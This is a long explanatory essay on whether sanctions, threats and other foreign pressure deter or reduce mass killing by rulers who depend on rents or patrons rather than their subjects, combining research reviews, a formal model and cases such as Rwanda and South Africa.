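# Foreign pressure and intervention as restraints on rulers who do not depend on their subjects

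## What foreign pressure is meant to do when subjects have no hold on a ruler

State killing is the deliberate killing of civilians by a government or by forces acting for it. Mass killing is state killing on a large scale, which many researchers define as at least 1,000 deaths. In *Mass Atrocities and their Prevention*, Anderton and Brauer (2019) found records of close to 200 episodes since 1900 in which a state killed at least that many civilians, its own or another state's. Including killings by rebels and militias since 1989, they put the toll at about 100 million people, which they regard as conservative. Between 1989 and 2017, rebels and militias began 39 such episodes and governments began 36, but governments killed roughly 1.9 million people, while rebels and militias killed 250,000.

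Most rulers never commit mass killing. Conscience, law and elections explain some of this restraint. Need explains some more, because a ruler who lives off subjects' work loses by killing them. Domestic dependence is a ruler's need for subjects' labour, taxes, military service or consent. Where it is weak, anyone hoping to prevent mass killing has to rely on external constraints. These are anything foreigners do, or that a ruler may expect them to do, that makes killing harder or more damaging to the ruler. Examples include sanctions, aid cuts, arms embargoes, trials, satellite photographs and armies. The foreign penalty is the total loss a ruler expects from foreigners if the killing goes ahead.

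### Four needs and what can replace them

The most basic thing a ruler needs from subjects is their labour. If a country's income comes from farms and workshops, a ruler who kills a tenth of the people loses roughly a tenth of the output every year afterwards. Oil revenue is different because a small crew, foreign if need be, can keep the wells running. It is the standard example of rents, meaning income that does not depend on subjects' work.

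Taxes give subjects a separate hold on a ruler, because people who pay them can hide income, leave, or demand a say in return. Hoeffler (2016) points out in *Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities* that states with large resource incomes rely less on taxes and so face less scrutiny of their budgets. Aid paid to a government can have the same effect.

Rulers also need soldiers, both to do the killing and to survive the anger it causes. They may need fewer than the number of deaths suggests. Research that Hoeffler reviews found that leaders in Bosnia and Rwanda had trouble getting regular troops to kill civilians, so they recruited thugs instead, some straight from prison. In Rwanda, about a tenth of the perpetrators caused 83 percent of the deaths. A patron, meaning a foreign state that arms, funds or shields a government, can make up much of the remaining shortage with weapons or troops.

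A ruler needs consent in the loose sense that officials carry out orders and enough other people don't revolt. Rulers buy consent or frighten people into it, and both take money. Rwanda's president Juvénal Habyarimana bought loyalty partly with coffee revenue, according to work that Anderton and Brauer summarise. When the world price of coffee fell, he turned towards repression, and foreign aid eased his shortage of money for a while before the genocide of 1994.

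Automation could in principle replace more of what subjects provide than oil does, though no ruler has yet automated to that extent. An oil state still needs people to serve in its army. Machines that farmed, built and stood guard would replace both workers and soldiers. Their owner would receive their output without having to tax anyone, and a strike or mutiny would stop very little.

The evidence is mixed on how far a ruler's dependence on his subjects protects them. Hoeffler reads the evidence as showing that armed groups with outside money put civilians at greater risk, and cites a study of African governments in which killing was associated with diamond deposits and oil production. Another study in Anderton and Brauer's survey found no significant effect of either. Even when one side's dependence on civilians protects them from that side, it can make them a target for the other. Guerrillas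 rely on civilians for food, shelter and information, and governments are more likely to commit mass killings when the guerrillas they are fighting have strong civilian support, apparently to cut off that supply.

Rulers who rely on oil revenue or a foreign patron instead of their subjects become dependent on outsiders. Oil is worth little without buyers, and a patron can withdraw support. Leverage is the extent to which a government is exposed to foreign pressure because it needs outside money, markets, arms or protection. A ruler who no longer depends on subjects because of oil exports may be highly exposed to such pressure. This exposure ends if the ruler achieves self-sufficiency, the ability to keep an economy and army running without foreign inputs at an acceptable cost.

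### The five links

For foreigners to change a ruler's mind, five things normally have to hold:

1. Outsiders learn of the killing, or see it coming.
2. They care enough to act.
3. They can impose a cost.
4. The ruler believes that they will.
5. The ruler values what they threaten more than what the killing achieves.

The whole chain can be unlikely to hold even when each link is likely to. If each of the five links held four times in five, given that the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold about one time in three (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). A bluff, however, can work even when foreigners don't care or can't act, if the ruler wrongly believes otherwise.

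Different forms of pressure depend on different links. Satellite images and open-source investigation provide knowledge but impose no penalty by themselves. Naming and shaming, which means publicising abuses and condemning those responsible in order to change their behaviour, is mostly an attempt to make outsiders care, and by itself it hurts only a ruler who minds the disgrace. International courts threaten a ruler's personal liberty, which nearly every ruler values, but somebody has to make the arrest. Sanctions, aid conditions and trade ties all require leverage, and even then they can fail at the fifth link, because a ruler can often pass the loss on to the population. Arms suppliers and patrons control what an embattled ruler values most, but it is doubtful whether they care. The Responsibility to Protect is a 2005 UN commitment that states must protect their populations from mass atrocities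 and that others may act through the Security Council if they fail. It is meant to settle in advance whether outsiders will act. Military force places a heavy burden on the sender, so the threat is hard to believe, but an army on the spot can obstruct killing whatever the ruler wants.

Stalin's deportations suggest that even very brutal rulers weigh costs. One study in Anderton and Brauer's survey matched 2.65 million Soviet arrest records to railway maps. The further people lived from a station and from the labour camps, the more likely they were to receive another sentence, such as prison or confiscation, instead of forced resettlement. So the regime economised, but it still punished remote villagers. Anderton and Brauer find something similar in their own modelling, where blocking one or several means of killing may do little or nothing for the victims because the perpetrators switch to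 others.

### Deterring, reducing and removing

Foreigners may try to deter killing, reduce it once it is under way, or remove the ruler responsible, and a method that works for one of these aims may fail for the others. A ruler who has not yet begun killing still has trade, aid and standing to lose. After the first massacres, much of that may already be gone, and fear of trial or revenge may be a reason to carry on. Removal does not require changing the ruler's mind, but someone must be willing to supply the army. Marshall, Gurr and Harff (2019), in *PITF*, a codebook for data on political violence, remark that the overthrow of a genocidal regime is usually decisive, and give Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia as the example.

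Statistical studies divide in the same way. Some examine what predicts the onset of killing, which bears on deterrence, and others examine what predicts the number of dead, which bears on reduction. Their results differ on average income. Of the thirteen studies of onset or occurrence that Anderton and Brauer list, only four find fairly consistently that richer countries are safer, while almost all the studies of severity find fewer deaths where incomes are higher. The split is milder for natural resources, where results for onset are mixed and a majority of the severity studies find more deaths. On this evidence, rents may matter more for how many people die than for whether the killing begins.

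Deterring mass atrocities also requires knowing when they are likely, and war is an imperfect warning sign. Hoeffler reports that about 93 percent of mass atrocities between 1900 and 2013 took place during civil wars. Anderton and Brauer, using a different set of cases, find that a fifth did not overlap with any war, and that in a third of the rest the killing began in an earlier year than the war.

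### Why a simple comparison misleads

Foreigners mostly put pressure on governments that are already killing people or are about to. Because of this selection problem, comparing governments under sanctions with governments that are not does not reliably show whether sanctions work.

A hypothetical example shows how badly it can distort a comparison. Take 200 governments in crisis, 100 at high risk of mass killing and 100 at low risk. Suppose sanctions cut the chance of killing from 60 to 45 percent in the high-risk group and from 10 to 5 percent in the low-risk group. Foreigners reasonably concentrate their sanctions on the high-risk group.

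| | Under sanctions | Killings | Not under sanctions | Killings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 80 | 36 (45%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Low risk | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 37 (37%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |

Sanctions have prevented 13 of the 50 mass killings that the left-hand group would have produced here without them. Killing is still nearly twice as common among the governments under sanctions as among the others, so a researcher who saw only the bottom row would conclude that sanctions make mass killing more likely.

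Researchers can try to correct for this by comparing similar cases, but they can match them only roughly because diplomats act on intelligence, rumour and judgement that no dataset records. *Modeling Selection Bias in Studies of Sanctions Efficacy* (Nooruddin 2002) tried to account for these unrecorded influences by modelling the American decision to impose sanctions together with their success, using 204 observations with sanctions out of a pool of 3,783. The unmeasured influences on the two steps had a correlation of −0.85, meaning that those that made sanctions more likely also tended to make them fail. A military dispute between the two countries, which the data did record, also made sanctions likelier and their success less likely. The method relies on a strong assumption that some factors, such as location in the Western Hemisphere, affect the decision to impose sanctions but not whether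 they work. The study also counted sanctions as successful if they achieved whatever Washington wanted, which often had nothing to do with killing.

Selection can also make pressure look more effective than it is, if foreigners leave the strongest governments alone and press weak ones that would have given way to almost anything. Nooruddin found weak statistical evidence that the United States was less likely to impose sanctions on major powers.

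Successful threats create a further difficulty because they leave little trace. A government that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has good reason to concede before they are imposed. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner 2003) found strong support for this in data on disputes over economic and regulatory aims. It is unknown whether this also holds for killing, but if it does, it could distort the comparison. If the table also included 30 high-risk governments that backed down when threatened, they would count as governments that were not under sanctions and did not kill. The high-risk row would then show 12 killings among 50 governments not under sanctions, or 24 percent, against 45 percent among those under them. Sanctions would wrongly appear to make killing more likely, even to a researcher who had sorted every case correctly by risk.

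Changes in monitoring can also distort the record of abuse. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argues that monitors such as Amnesty International and the US State Department have come to look harder and in more places for abuse, and to class more acts as abuse. Guatemalan state agents were making opponents disappear in the 1960s, but Amnesty, which at first focused on political prisoners, did not document the practice until 1976. When Fariss adjusted for the rising standard, a flat trend since the 1970s became an improvement. Clark and Sikkink, in *Information Effects and Human Rights Data*, compared the usual indices with the findings of Latin American truth commissions and also urge caution about trends. This is a problem for studies of foreign pressure because pressure attracts monitors, and more monitors document more abuse, so a government's record can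 look worse even if its conduct has not changed.

Within a single country, researchers can sometimes avoid these problems by finding a chance event that changed people's exposure to violence. Hoeffler describes a study of Rwanda that used rainfall. Heavy rain made local roads impassable for the armed groups, and there was less killing in hard-to-reach villages. Comparable chance events that impose sanctions on some countries but not others are hard to find. There are also few cases to study. The most widely used list of genocides has only 45 episodes since 1955, and dividing them by type of pressure, patron and strength of the state leaves some categories with two or three cases or none.

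### The main data and their gaps

That list comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the US Central Intelligence Agency. It covers genocide and politicide, which Marshall and colleagues define as sustained policies that kill a substantial portion of a group. They distinguish genocide, whose victims belong to a communal group, such as an ethnic or religious one, from politicide, whose victims are identified by their political opposition. Episodes must last at least six months to qualify, a rule described in the codebook as somewhat arbitrary, so the list excludes a massacre that ends within a week. The compilers stopped updating the list of events as of 2010.

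The worst gap for anyone studying deterrence is the lack of data on attempts that failed. Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues (2020), in *Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset*, observe that a list of completed genocides excludes those that outsiders may have stopped early, and suggest East Timor in 1999 and Libya and Ivory Coast in 2011 as possible examples. Their own dataset uses a much lower threshold of at least 25 civilians killed in a year with the aim of destroying a political, ethnic or religious group or making it fear for its survival. It contains 201 episodes between 1946 and 2017, by governments and by rebels. However, coders must judge intent, and better news coverage may have raised the count of recent attempts. A third collection, of state-sponsored mass killing, avoids most of the difficulty of judging intent by counting any episode in which a state kills 1,000 civilians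 from a discrete group. Some of its episodes last twenty years or more, which makes it hard to say when the worst killing began.

These choices change results. The Task Force treats all of Sudan's first civil war, from 1956 to 1972, as a genocide, while Butcher and colleagues found two massacres in 1965 that met their criteria. They ran the same statistical model on both lists and found that richer countries were significantly less likely to begin a genocide or politicide by their own measure, but not by the Task Force's.

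Indices of abuse cover far more countries and far milder conduct. The best known is the Political Terror Scale, which grades some 200 countries and territories from 1976 to 2021 on violations such as torture, political imprisonment and killing by the state (*PTS Codebook V230*). It has five grades, so a government that kills thousands and one that kills hundreds of thousands can both receive the worst grade.

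Researchers use severity scales to track the number of deaths. The Task Force's scale runs from 0, for fewer than 300 deaths in a year, to 5, for more than 256,000, and the toll doubles at most steps. In a few episodes, the compilers could not estimate deaths for each year separately, so they spread the estimated total evenly across the period. The scale cannot show whether an embargo in the third year of such an episode slowed the killing.

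## A model of when killing pays and how large a foreign penalty must be

A foreign penalty deters a ruler from mass killing only if it outweighs what the ruler would gain. *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) offers a way to estimate that gain. Its model treats mass killing as one group's way of keeping a country's income from another, and leaves out hatred and fear of disgrace.

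### Two groups and one income

The groups are i and j, with Ni and Nj members, N in total. Group j rules. Each period the country produces βN + R, where β is labour productivity, the amount each person adds to output, and R is rents. The rulers announce how they will divide the output, and then each group decides whether to fight. War breaks out unless both choose peace. A war destroys d of that period's output. The winner keeps the rest, holds power afterwards and decides how many of the losers to kill.

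The last parameter, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that people put on next period's income relative to this period's. If δ is 0.9, an income of 1 in every period forever is worth 10 today.

The winner loses the labour of anyone it kills, but it no longer has to share with them or fear what they would do if they came to power. Anderton and Brauer describe this fear as a commitment problem, in which neither group can make a binding promise to spare the other later, so each has a reason to attack while it can.

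When nothing limits what the winner may do, peace can hold only if

R ≤ (d − βN)(1 − δ) + δβNj

The right-hand side is the rent threshold. Its first part concerns the present, when war is less tempting if it destroys more (d) and more tempting if there is more current output to seize (βN). The factor (1 − δ) makes this part small for patient people, because the destruction and the seizure happen only once. The second part, δβNj, is the future labour that the subjects would lose if they rebelled, won and killed the rulers, which makes rebellion less attractive.

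The condition is easier to follow as a sum. In permanent peace, the two groups together have income worth

(βN + R)/(1 − δ)

If the rulers instead keep all of this period's output and exterminate the subjects, they get

βN + R + δ(βNj + R)/(1 − δ)

If the subjects fight, their chance of winning is their share of the population, so they can expect

(Ni/N) × [βN + R − d + δ(βNi + R)/(1 − δ)]

Peace is possible only if the first amount is at least as large as the other two combined. Otherwise, however the income is divided, one group will do better by breaking the peace. Rearranging that requirement gives the rent threshold.

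The groups may settle on violence even below the threshold, because the model has several possible outcomes and some are violent. Violence is also not always a failure to coordinate, because for some parameter values the outcome with the largest total income for the two groups involves war and mass killing, a result Anderton and Brauer call disturbing.

### Adding a foreign penalty

Now suppose that foreigners will impose a one-off loss of P on group j if it exterminates group i. This penalty is an addition made here and is not in the paper. It reduces the rulers' gain from killing by P, so peace becomes possible when

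income in peace ≥ (rulers' gain from killing − P) + subjects' expected gain from fighting

Multiplying both sides by (N/Ni)(1 − δ) and solving for R gives

R ≤ (d − βN)(1 − δ) + δβNj + (N/Ni)(1 − δ)P

The penalty therefore raises the rent threshold by (N/Ni)(1 − δ)P. The increase is larger when the threatened group is small, because a small group has little chance in a war and will accept less to keep the peace. It is smaller when the rulers are patient, because they weigh a one-time loss against a long stream of income.

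Two hypothetical countries each produce 150 per period. In both, war destroys 50, each group has 50 members and δ is 0.9. The first country gets 100 from labour and 50 from rents, while the second gets all 150 from rents.

| | Labour and rents | Rents alone |
|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity (β) | 1 | 0 |
| Rents (R) | 50 | 150 |
| Rent threshold with no penalty | 40 | 5 |
| Present value of all output in peace | 1,500 | 1,500 |
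| Rulers' gain from killing | 1,050 | 1,500 |
| Subjects' expected gain from fighting | 500 | 725 |
| Penalty needed | 50 | 725 |

In the first country, rents exceed the threshold by 10. Each unit of penalty raises the threshold by 0.2, so a penalty of 50 is enough to prevent the killing. In the second country, rents exceed the threshold by 145, so the penalty must be 725, nearly half the present value of everything the country will ever produce. The countries are equally rich, but killing the subjects costs the first country's rulers 450 in lost labour and the second country's rulers nothing.

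Few real penalties are a single loss. To deter the rulers of the second country, sanctions that began at once and never ended would have to take 72.5 per period from them, or 48 percent of the country's income. If the rulers expected sanctions to lapse after five periods, the sanctions would have to take about 177 per period, which is more than the country earns. In the first country, sanctions that took about 12 per period for five periods would be enough.

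P is also the loss that rulers expect, which may be much smaller than the loss foreigners threaten. If rulers think there is a one-in-three chance that foreigners will follow through, the threatened loss must be three times as large. That is 150 in the first country, which is still modest, and 2,175 in the second. No economic measure can take 2,175 from a country whose entire future output is worth 1,500. A threat to the rulers' lives or liberty might still be enough to deter them.

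Foreigners can also cut off only the income that depends on them. If the second country earns all its rents by exporting oil, a complete and permanent embargo would cost its rulers 1,500, about twice what is needed. If foreigners buy only 40 percent of its output, the same embargo would cost them 600, which is not enough. In the first country, foreign control over a twentieth of output would be enough. It therefore takes a larger penalty to deter rulers who depend less on their subjects, and foreigners can impose less of a penalty if those rulers also depend less on them. Rulers whose income came from machines at home could be independent of both subjects and foreigners.

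These figures are in arbitrary units, and nobody knows the right values of d and δ for a real government, so the contrast between the two countries is more reliable than either number. The contrast also assumes that the subjects still expect to be exterminated if they fight and lose. If the penalty led them to expect mercy, fighting would be less dangerous for them, they would demand more to stay at peace, and the penalty would have to be larger.

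*Penalizing Atrocities* (Kydd 2022) finds that a larger penalty for killing civilians makes war more likely but can still reduce the expected level of atrocities. In the same model, strengthening the weaker side to force negotiations does worse, because it prolongs the war and leads the government to commit more atrocities. This matters for any outsider who hopes to protect civilians by arming them. *The Road to Hell?* (Kydd and Straus 2013) models the related worry that the prospect of rescue encourages rebellion.

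### Caps on killing and demands to share

Foreigners who cannot rule out killing altogether may still be able to limit it, but Esteban and colleagues find that a tighter limit is not always safer. They cap the number of people the winner of a war can kill and calculate the rent threshold at five levels of the cap. As the cap rises from 5 to 40, the threshold rises from 114 to 125, 141 and 143, then falls to 131.

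In that example, peace cannot hold under the loosest cap in a country with rents of 135, because its rents exceed the threshold of 131. Tightening the cap by one or two steps raises the threshold above 135 and makes peace possible. Tightening it further lowers the threshold to 125 and then 114, and peace fails again. Fewer people can die in each round of killing under the tightest cap than under the loosest, so the tightest cap may still save lives even though it does not prevent the war.

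A higher cap could move the threshold in either direction. It makes victory more valuable, because the winner can get rid of more of its rivals, but it also makes defeat more frightening, because fewer of the losers survive to try again. Anderton and Brauer add that a ruling group that cannot eliminate its rivals may still want to weaken them, in case they later take power and do the same.

In the worked example, the rulers either exterminate the subjects or leave them alone, so a larger penalty always makes peace easier. But real threats often apply only when violence crosses some threshold, such as the use of a particular weapon or a massacre too large to ignore. A ruler facing such a threat can kill up to that threshold without being penalized, so the threat is closer to a cap on killing than to a penalty on all of it.

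Demands for fair sharing can backfire for a simpler reason, which is that they reduce what rulers get from peace. This raises the penalty needed to deter killing, especially where a small penalty would otherwise have worked. In the first country of the worked example, killing would bring the rulers 1,050. If foreigners required them to give the subjects half of all output, peace would bring them only 750. Assuming that rulers who kill also ignore the sharing rule, the necessary penalty rises from 50 to 300. In the second country it rises only from 725 to 750, because the rulers there already had to give the subjects almost half.

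Rwanda before 1994 may be an example. Anderton and Brauer summarise a model by the economist Philip Verwimp in which Habyarimana's government faced two rivals, a domestic opposition seeking democracy and a rebel army. As the rebels gained ground, the opposition had more reason to resist, and buying it off or repressing it became more expensive. The government faced having to share the state budget. On Verwimp's account, it avoided this by splitting the opposition, killing moderate Hutu and presenting all Tutsi as rebels, and finally by genocide. This is one interpretation of one case, and the model was built with that case in mind, but it shows how a regime can come to see killing as an alternative to sharing power.

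Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2016), in *Incentives and Constraints for Mass Killings*, note that mass killings typically come at the end of civil wars, that groups in power carry them out, and that they sometimes follow outside pressure on those groups. They advise that judging a cap on killing, or minimum standards for the treatment of a defeated minority, requires considering a country's economic structure and social divisions. Terms for sharing that are safe where rulers need workers could be dangerous where rulers depend on oil, unless a credible penalty backs those terms.

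### How far the evidence supports the model

Esteban and colleagues tested their predictions on country data for 1960 to 2007, using a logit, which estimates how various factors change the odds of an event. Mass killing was under way in 268 country-years (a country-year is one country in one year). As the model predicts, the risk of mass killing rose with rents and fell with labour productivity. A second analysis, which followed ethnic groups instead of whole countries, also supported the role of resources such as oil, gas and diamonds.

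The 268 country-years come from only 28 countries, an average of nearly ten years each, so there are far fewer than 268 independent cases. In most of those years, the killing had continued from an earlier year. The association with rents may therefore reflect how long killing lasts as much as whether it starts. That would fit the mixed results on natural resources in other studies of onset.

The country analysis also lacks country fixed effects, which would have compared each country with itself at other times, so part of the association could come from lasting differences between countries. For example, colonial conquest might leave a country with both a mining economy and bitter divisions between its peoples. The result is consistent with the model but does not establish that a rise in oil income would make a given government more likely to kill.

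None of this tests whether a foreign penalty works, since lists of completed killings leave out the rulers whom foreigners deterred. There is better evidence for the more basic assumption that killers respond to disincentives. Besides the research on Stalin's deportations, Anderton and Brauer describe a study of 80,000 events in Africa between 1997 and 2010, which found more violence against civilians where roads were denser and attacks therefore easier. But bad roads are certain to hinder an attack immediately, while a foreign penalty comes later, if at all.

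The model also simplifies by treating each of the two groups as a single person, so a loss to the ruling group is a loss to whoever gives the orders. In practice, a president may order the killing while businesses and ordinary members of the group bear the sanctions. The relevant P is then the part of the penalty that the president feels.

The model's most serious omission is any motive for killing other than income and the power that secures it. Those motives fit some of what Nazi Germany did in the east, where it conquered areas with little industry. Germany needed fewer workers there, and in the historian Christopher Browning's account the rest of the population came to look like "useless eaters". In the model, that phrase corresponds to a β of zero or below, since people who produce nothing still have to eat. But income and power explain poorly why Germany singled out Jews across a whole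 continent.

The economist Edward Glaeser, whose work Anderton and Brauer review, argues that politicians spread hatred of a minority when it helps them in a dispute over policy. In Italy, both left and right opposed the Church's political power, and Jews supported parties on both sides, so neither side had much to gain from attacking them. Glaeser reports that political antisemitism was largely absent there from 1860 to 1935. Where politicians spread hatred for such reasons, a model based on material interests may still roughly predict when killing becomes attractive.

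Other killers want the destruction for its own sake. A ruler who values it at H behaves as if the penalty were P − H. In the first country of the worked example, an H of 300 would raise the necessary penalty from 50 to 350, even though the rulers depend on their subjects' labour. Anderton and Brauer also discuss models in which believers give up income to convert or eliminate those who reject their ideology. If rulers would give up anything for that end, no penalty is large enough, and foreigners can protect the victims only by making the killing physically harder or removing the rulers.

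## Whether economic sanctions reduce repression and killing

Economic sanctions are limits that governments place on trade, finance or aid to change what another government does. Comprehensive sanctions stop nearly all trade with a country. Sectoral sanctions hit one part of its economy, such as oil or banking. Targeted sanctions freeze the assets of named people or bar them from travelling.

In the worked example of the two countries, permanent sanctions that took about 3 percent of national income would deter the rulers who needed their subjects' labour, but it would take 48 percent to deter the rulers who lived on rents. Real sanctions usually cost far less. *A Hand upon the Throat of the Nation* (Wood 2008) estimated that American sanctions lowered the target's GDP by about 0.4 percent, and that UN economic sanctions lowered it by about 2.3 percent for each step up in severity. If the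 threatened group were a tenth of the population instead of half, sanctions would have to take only about 10 percent to deter the rulers who lived on rents, but most would still be too small.

### Why sanctions might restrain a ruler or provoke one

*The human rights effect of economic sanctions* (Devpolicy, 2023), an essay by the political scientist Dursun Peksen, describes the reasoning of governments that impose sanctions. They expect a target government with less money and equipment to be less able to repress. They also expect some of its supporters to desert it because it has fewer tax breaks, luxury imports and good salaries to hand out, and citizens to blame it for their hardship and join the opposition.

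Peksen thinks events rarely go this way, mainly because the ruler decides who bears the shortages. Wood reports that Ian Smith's white minority government in Rhodesia shifted the burden of British and UN sanctions onto the black majority. It made business leaders' chances to profit from scarcity depend on their loyalty, and it harassed white moderates who objected. Slobodan Milošević used a similar method in Yugoslavia. Sanctions can therefore give a ruler a new means of control, because anyone who wants scarce goods has to stay on good terms with the government.

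Rulers can also keep their supporters loyal by force. Saddam Hussein executed dozens of senior Republican Guard officers in 2000, ten years into the UN embargo on Iraq. Peksen (2022) notes in a review of the research that sanctions can increase protest, but that most governments respond with more violence. A government short of money may also spend less on supervising its police, who then commit more abuses on their own initiative.

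Broad sanctions meant to work by angering the public should be least effective against rulers who do not depend on their subjects, because these rulers lose little by cracking down. Desertion by officers and officials threatens them more, but they can spend whatever rents they still receive on preventing it.

### What the cross-national studies found

Wood examined 157 countries between 1976 and 2001, using the five grades of the Political Terror Scale. The method, an ordered probit, estimates how each factor shifts a government's chances of landing in each grade. Wood allowed for civil war, protest, democracy, income and the government's recent record, among other things. These are the estimates for an already repressive government, in the fourth grade, with no civil war:

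| Sanctions the year before | Chance of moving to the worst grade | Chance of improving by one grade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 53% |
| US, mild | 7% | 47% |
| US, moderate | 10% | 41% |
| US, comprehensive | 14% | 35% |
| UN, mild | 9% | 43% |
| UN, moderate | 16% | 33% |
| UN, comprehensive | 25% | 24% |

The last row is based on very few cases, such as Southern Rhodesia, Yugoslavia and Iraq. The mild UN sanctions were mostly arms embargoes, and Wood's separate estimate of their effect was not statistically significant. In a further test, protest rose in the year after sanctions began and repression rose with protest, which supported the idea that rulers repress because they feel threatened. Slower economic growth had no significant direct effect on repression.

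*Better or worse?* (Peksen 2009) reached a similar conclusion for 1981 to 2000, using an index of disappearances, extrajudicial killings, torture and political imprisonment. Sanctions did more damage when they were extensive rather than partial, and when several governments imposed them rather than one. These abuses increased even when the stated purpose of the sanctions was to improve human rights.

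All of these findings face a selection problem, because countries are not sanctioned at random. Wood used a model that first predicted which countries would face sanctions, and still found an association between sanctions and repression. *Precision-Guided or Blunt?*, a working paper by Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier (2016), did not find this association after accounting for selection. It reviewed 11 published articles, most of which reported that sanctions harmed human rights, and criticised the literature for ignoring selection. Its own estimates used 2,594 observations from 1981 to 2011. American sanctions were in force in 235 of these, and in 113 of the 235 the United States had cited human rights as a reason.

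Countries under sanctions scored about one standard deviation lower on human rights than others. For basic rights, which cover the same four abuses as Peksen's index, the gap shrank to 0.099 once Gutmann and colleagues allowed for income, conflict and lasting differences between countries. On that estimate, sanctions account for about a tenth of the raw gap. Gutmann and colleagues then accounted for how countries come to be sanctioned, predicting sanctions from a country's distance from Washington, its genetic distance from the United States (a stand-in for barriers to trade and migration) and its UN voting record. The estimate fell to 0.064 and was no longer statistically significant.

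The harm may remain, because the standard error grew by 40 percent and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a slight improvement to a deterioration of 0.17, a range that includes the original 0.099. The model also showed no significant sign of hidden selection for basic rights. The average harm from American sanctions therefore seems small and uncertain. Political rights and civil liberties did get significantly worse, even with selection modelled. Costly sanctions did no more damage to basic rights than less costly ones, contrary to the pattern in Wood's table, though there were only 76 observations of costly sanctions.

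All these indices mix killing with lesser abuses. Krain studied killing directly in *The effect of economic sanctions on the severity of genocides or politicides*, which covers genocides and politicides under way between 1976 and 2008. Sanctions made them neither more nor less severe. The result held for the number, cost, breadth and duration of sanctions, and whether or not an international organisation backed them.

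The usual scale of severity is so coarse that sanctions could save a quarter of the victims without lowering an episode's grade. Selection effects could also hide a modest benefit. But if sanctions regularly stopped genocides, the effect would probably have appeared in Krain's results.

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Many governments in Wood's sample could still become more repressive, and a wave of arrests and torture is enough to move one into a worse grade. The governments Krain studied had already chosen mass killing and had presumably accepted the risk of sanctions. Gutmann and colleagues studied only American sanctions, which often leave the target free to trade with others, while Wood's largest effects come from UN embargoes. The evidence on killing itself remains thin. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Effect of Comprehensive Economic Sanctions on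 Mass Atrocities and Closely-Related Outcomes* covers 29 research reports, only three of them on mass atrocities, and describes the findings as mixed.

### Targeted sanctions and threats

The suffering in Iraq in the 1990s persuaded many governments to move from broad embargoes to targeted sanctions. There is little sign so far that targeted sanctions provoke less repression, though in principle they should, because they give the ruler less hardship to pass on and the public less reason to revolt. Gutmann and colleagues cite a study of African countries in which targeted UN sanctions were no less harmful than conventional ones.

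Sudan faced both kinds of sanctions. The United States imposed a trade embargo in 1997 because of the government's links with terrorists, so when mass killing began in Darfur in 2003 it had little trade left that it could threaten to cut off. In 2006 it froze the assets of people connected with the violence, and in 2007 it added more names because the atrocities were continuing. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's account does not indicate that either step stopped the atrocities.

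Soest and Wahman (2014), in *The Underestimated Effect of Democratic Sanctions*, are more hopeful about sanctions that explicitly demand democracy. According to Gutmann and colleagues' summary, their statistical analysis found that such sanctions coincided with moves towards democracy, but found no significant link between sanctions and political repression. Soest and Wahman acknowledge some conspicuous failures, such as Zimbabwe, where Robert Mugabe's government came under EU and US sanctions in 2002 and remained stable and highly repressive.

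Drezner's evidence that threats can work before sanctions begin comes from economic and regulatory disputes. Krain found that threats had no effect on the severity of genocides and politicides, alone or combined with other measures. Wood cites research finding that American threats against China after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 brought no improvement and may have backfired. A government can usually change a trade rule and stay in office, but it may lose power if it stops repressing its opponents.

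### Deaths caused by sanctions

Sanctions can also kill civilians by cutting public revenue and imports of food and medicine. *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, 2025) uses the Global Sanctions Database and death rates in 152 countries from 1971 to 2021. It compares countries under sanctions with countries without them, giving more weight to those without sanctions that resembled the sanctioned ones. It estimates that unilateral sanctions, meaning American or European ones without a parallel UN measure, caused 564,258 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021 (95 percent confidence interval 367,838 to 760,677). Battles killed about 106,000 people a year in the same period.

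Economic sanctions raised infant mortality by about 6 percent in their first three years and by about 10 percent after seven or more. UN sanctions had no detectable effect, which is surprising because they did the most economic damage in Wood's data. The reason may be that many UN sanctions restrict arms or travel but not ordinary trade.

As a check, Rodríguez and colleagues treated countries' UN votes as a roughly random influence on whether they were sanctioned, because the United States and the EU rarely punish governments that vote with them. But in Gutmann and colleagues' data, voting did not significantly predict American sanctions, so this check may be weaker than it looks, though the main estimate does not depend on it.

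Santos and colleagues argue, on the contrary, that sanctions can improve welfare. Rodríguez (2026), in *On the implausibility of the benign sanctions hypothesis*, replies that their comparison assumes that the country in question would otherwise have suffered the largest economic collapse ever documented. The Center for Economic and Policy Research, a think tank in Washington, funded the 2025 study, but the direction of its findings has some independent support. Gutmann and colleagues report from their other work that American sanctions reduce life expectancy by almost half a year. Even cuts in aid seem to do harm. Think Global Health describes an analysis of 88 aid sanctions between 1990 and 2019 in which infant mortality rose by 3.1 percent and maternal mortality by 6.4 percent.

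Rodríguez and colleagues estimate that unilateral sanctions cause extra deaths equal to about 0.02 percent of the population a year. In a country of 20 million, that would be 4,000 people a year, or 20,000 over five years. If the estimate is roughly right, sanctions of average harshness could prevent a massacre of 10,000 and still kill more people than they saved.

These deaths also put little pressure on the ruler, even one who depends on workers. In the authors' estimates for all sanctions since 1970, 77 percent of the dead were either under 15 or between 60 and 80, and so mostly outside the labour force.

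### South Africa

The strongest case for sanctions is South Africa, where a white minority government maintained apartheid from 1948 until the early 1990s. Apartheid classified people by race and denied the black majority the vote. Police killed at least 69 people at Sharpeville in 1960, and hundreds more in the uprising that began in Soweto in 1976. But the government never tried to exterminate the majority, so the case is better evidence about ending repression than about stopping mass killing.

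South Africa had gold, coal and an arms industry, but it had no crude oil of its own and relied on foreign capital and machinery. It made some fuel from coal and paid a premium to traders who ignored the oil embargo. Capital was harder to replace. In 1985, with the black townships in revolt, Chase Manhattan refused to renew its short-term loans. Other banks followed, and the government suspended repayments on more than half of its foreign debt. The next year the US Congress overrode President Reagan's veto and banned new investment and imports of South African coal, steel and some other goods.

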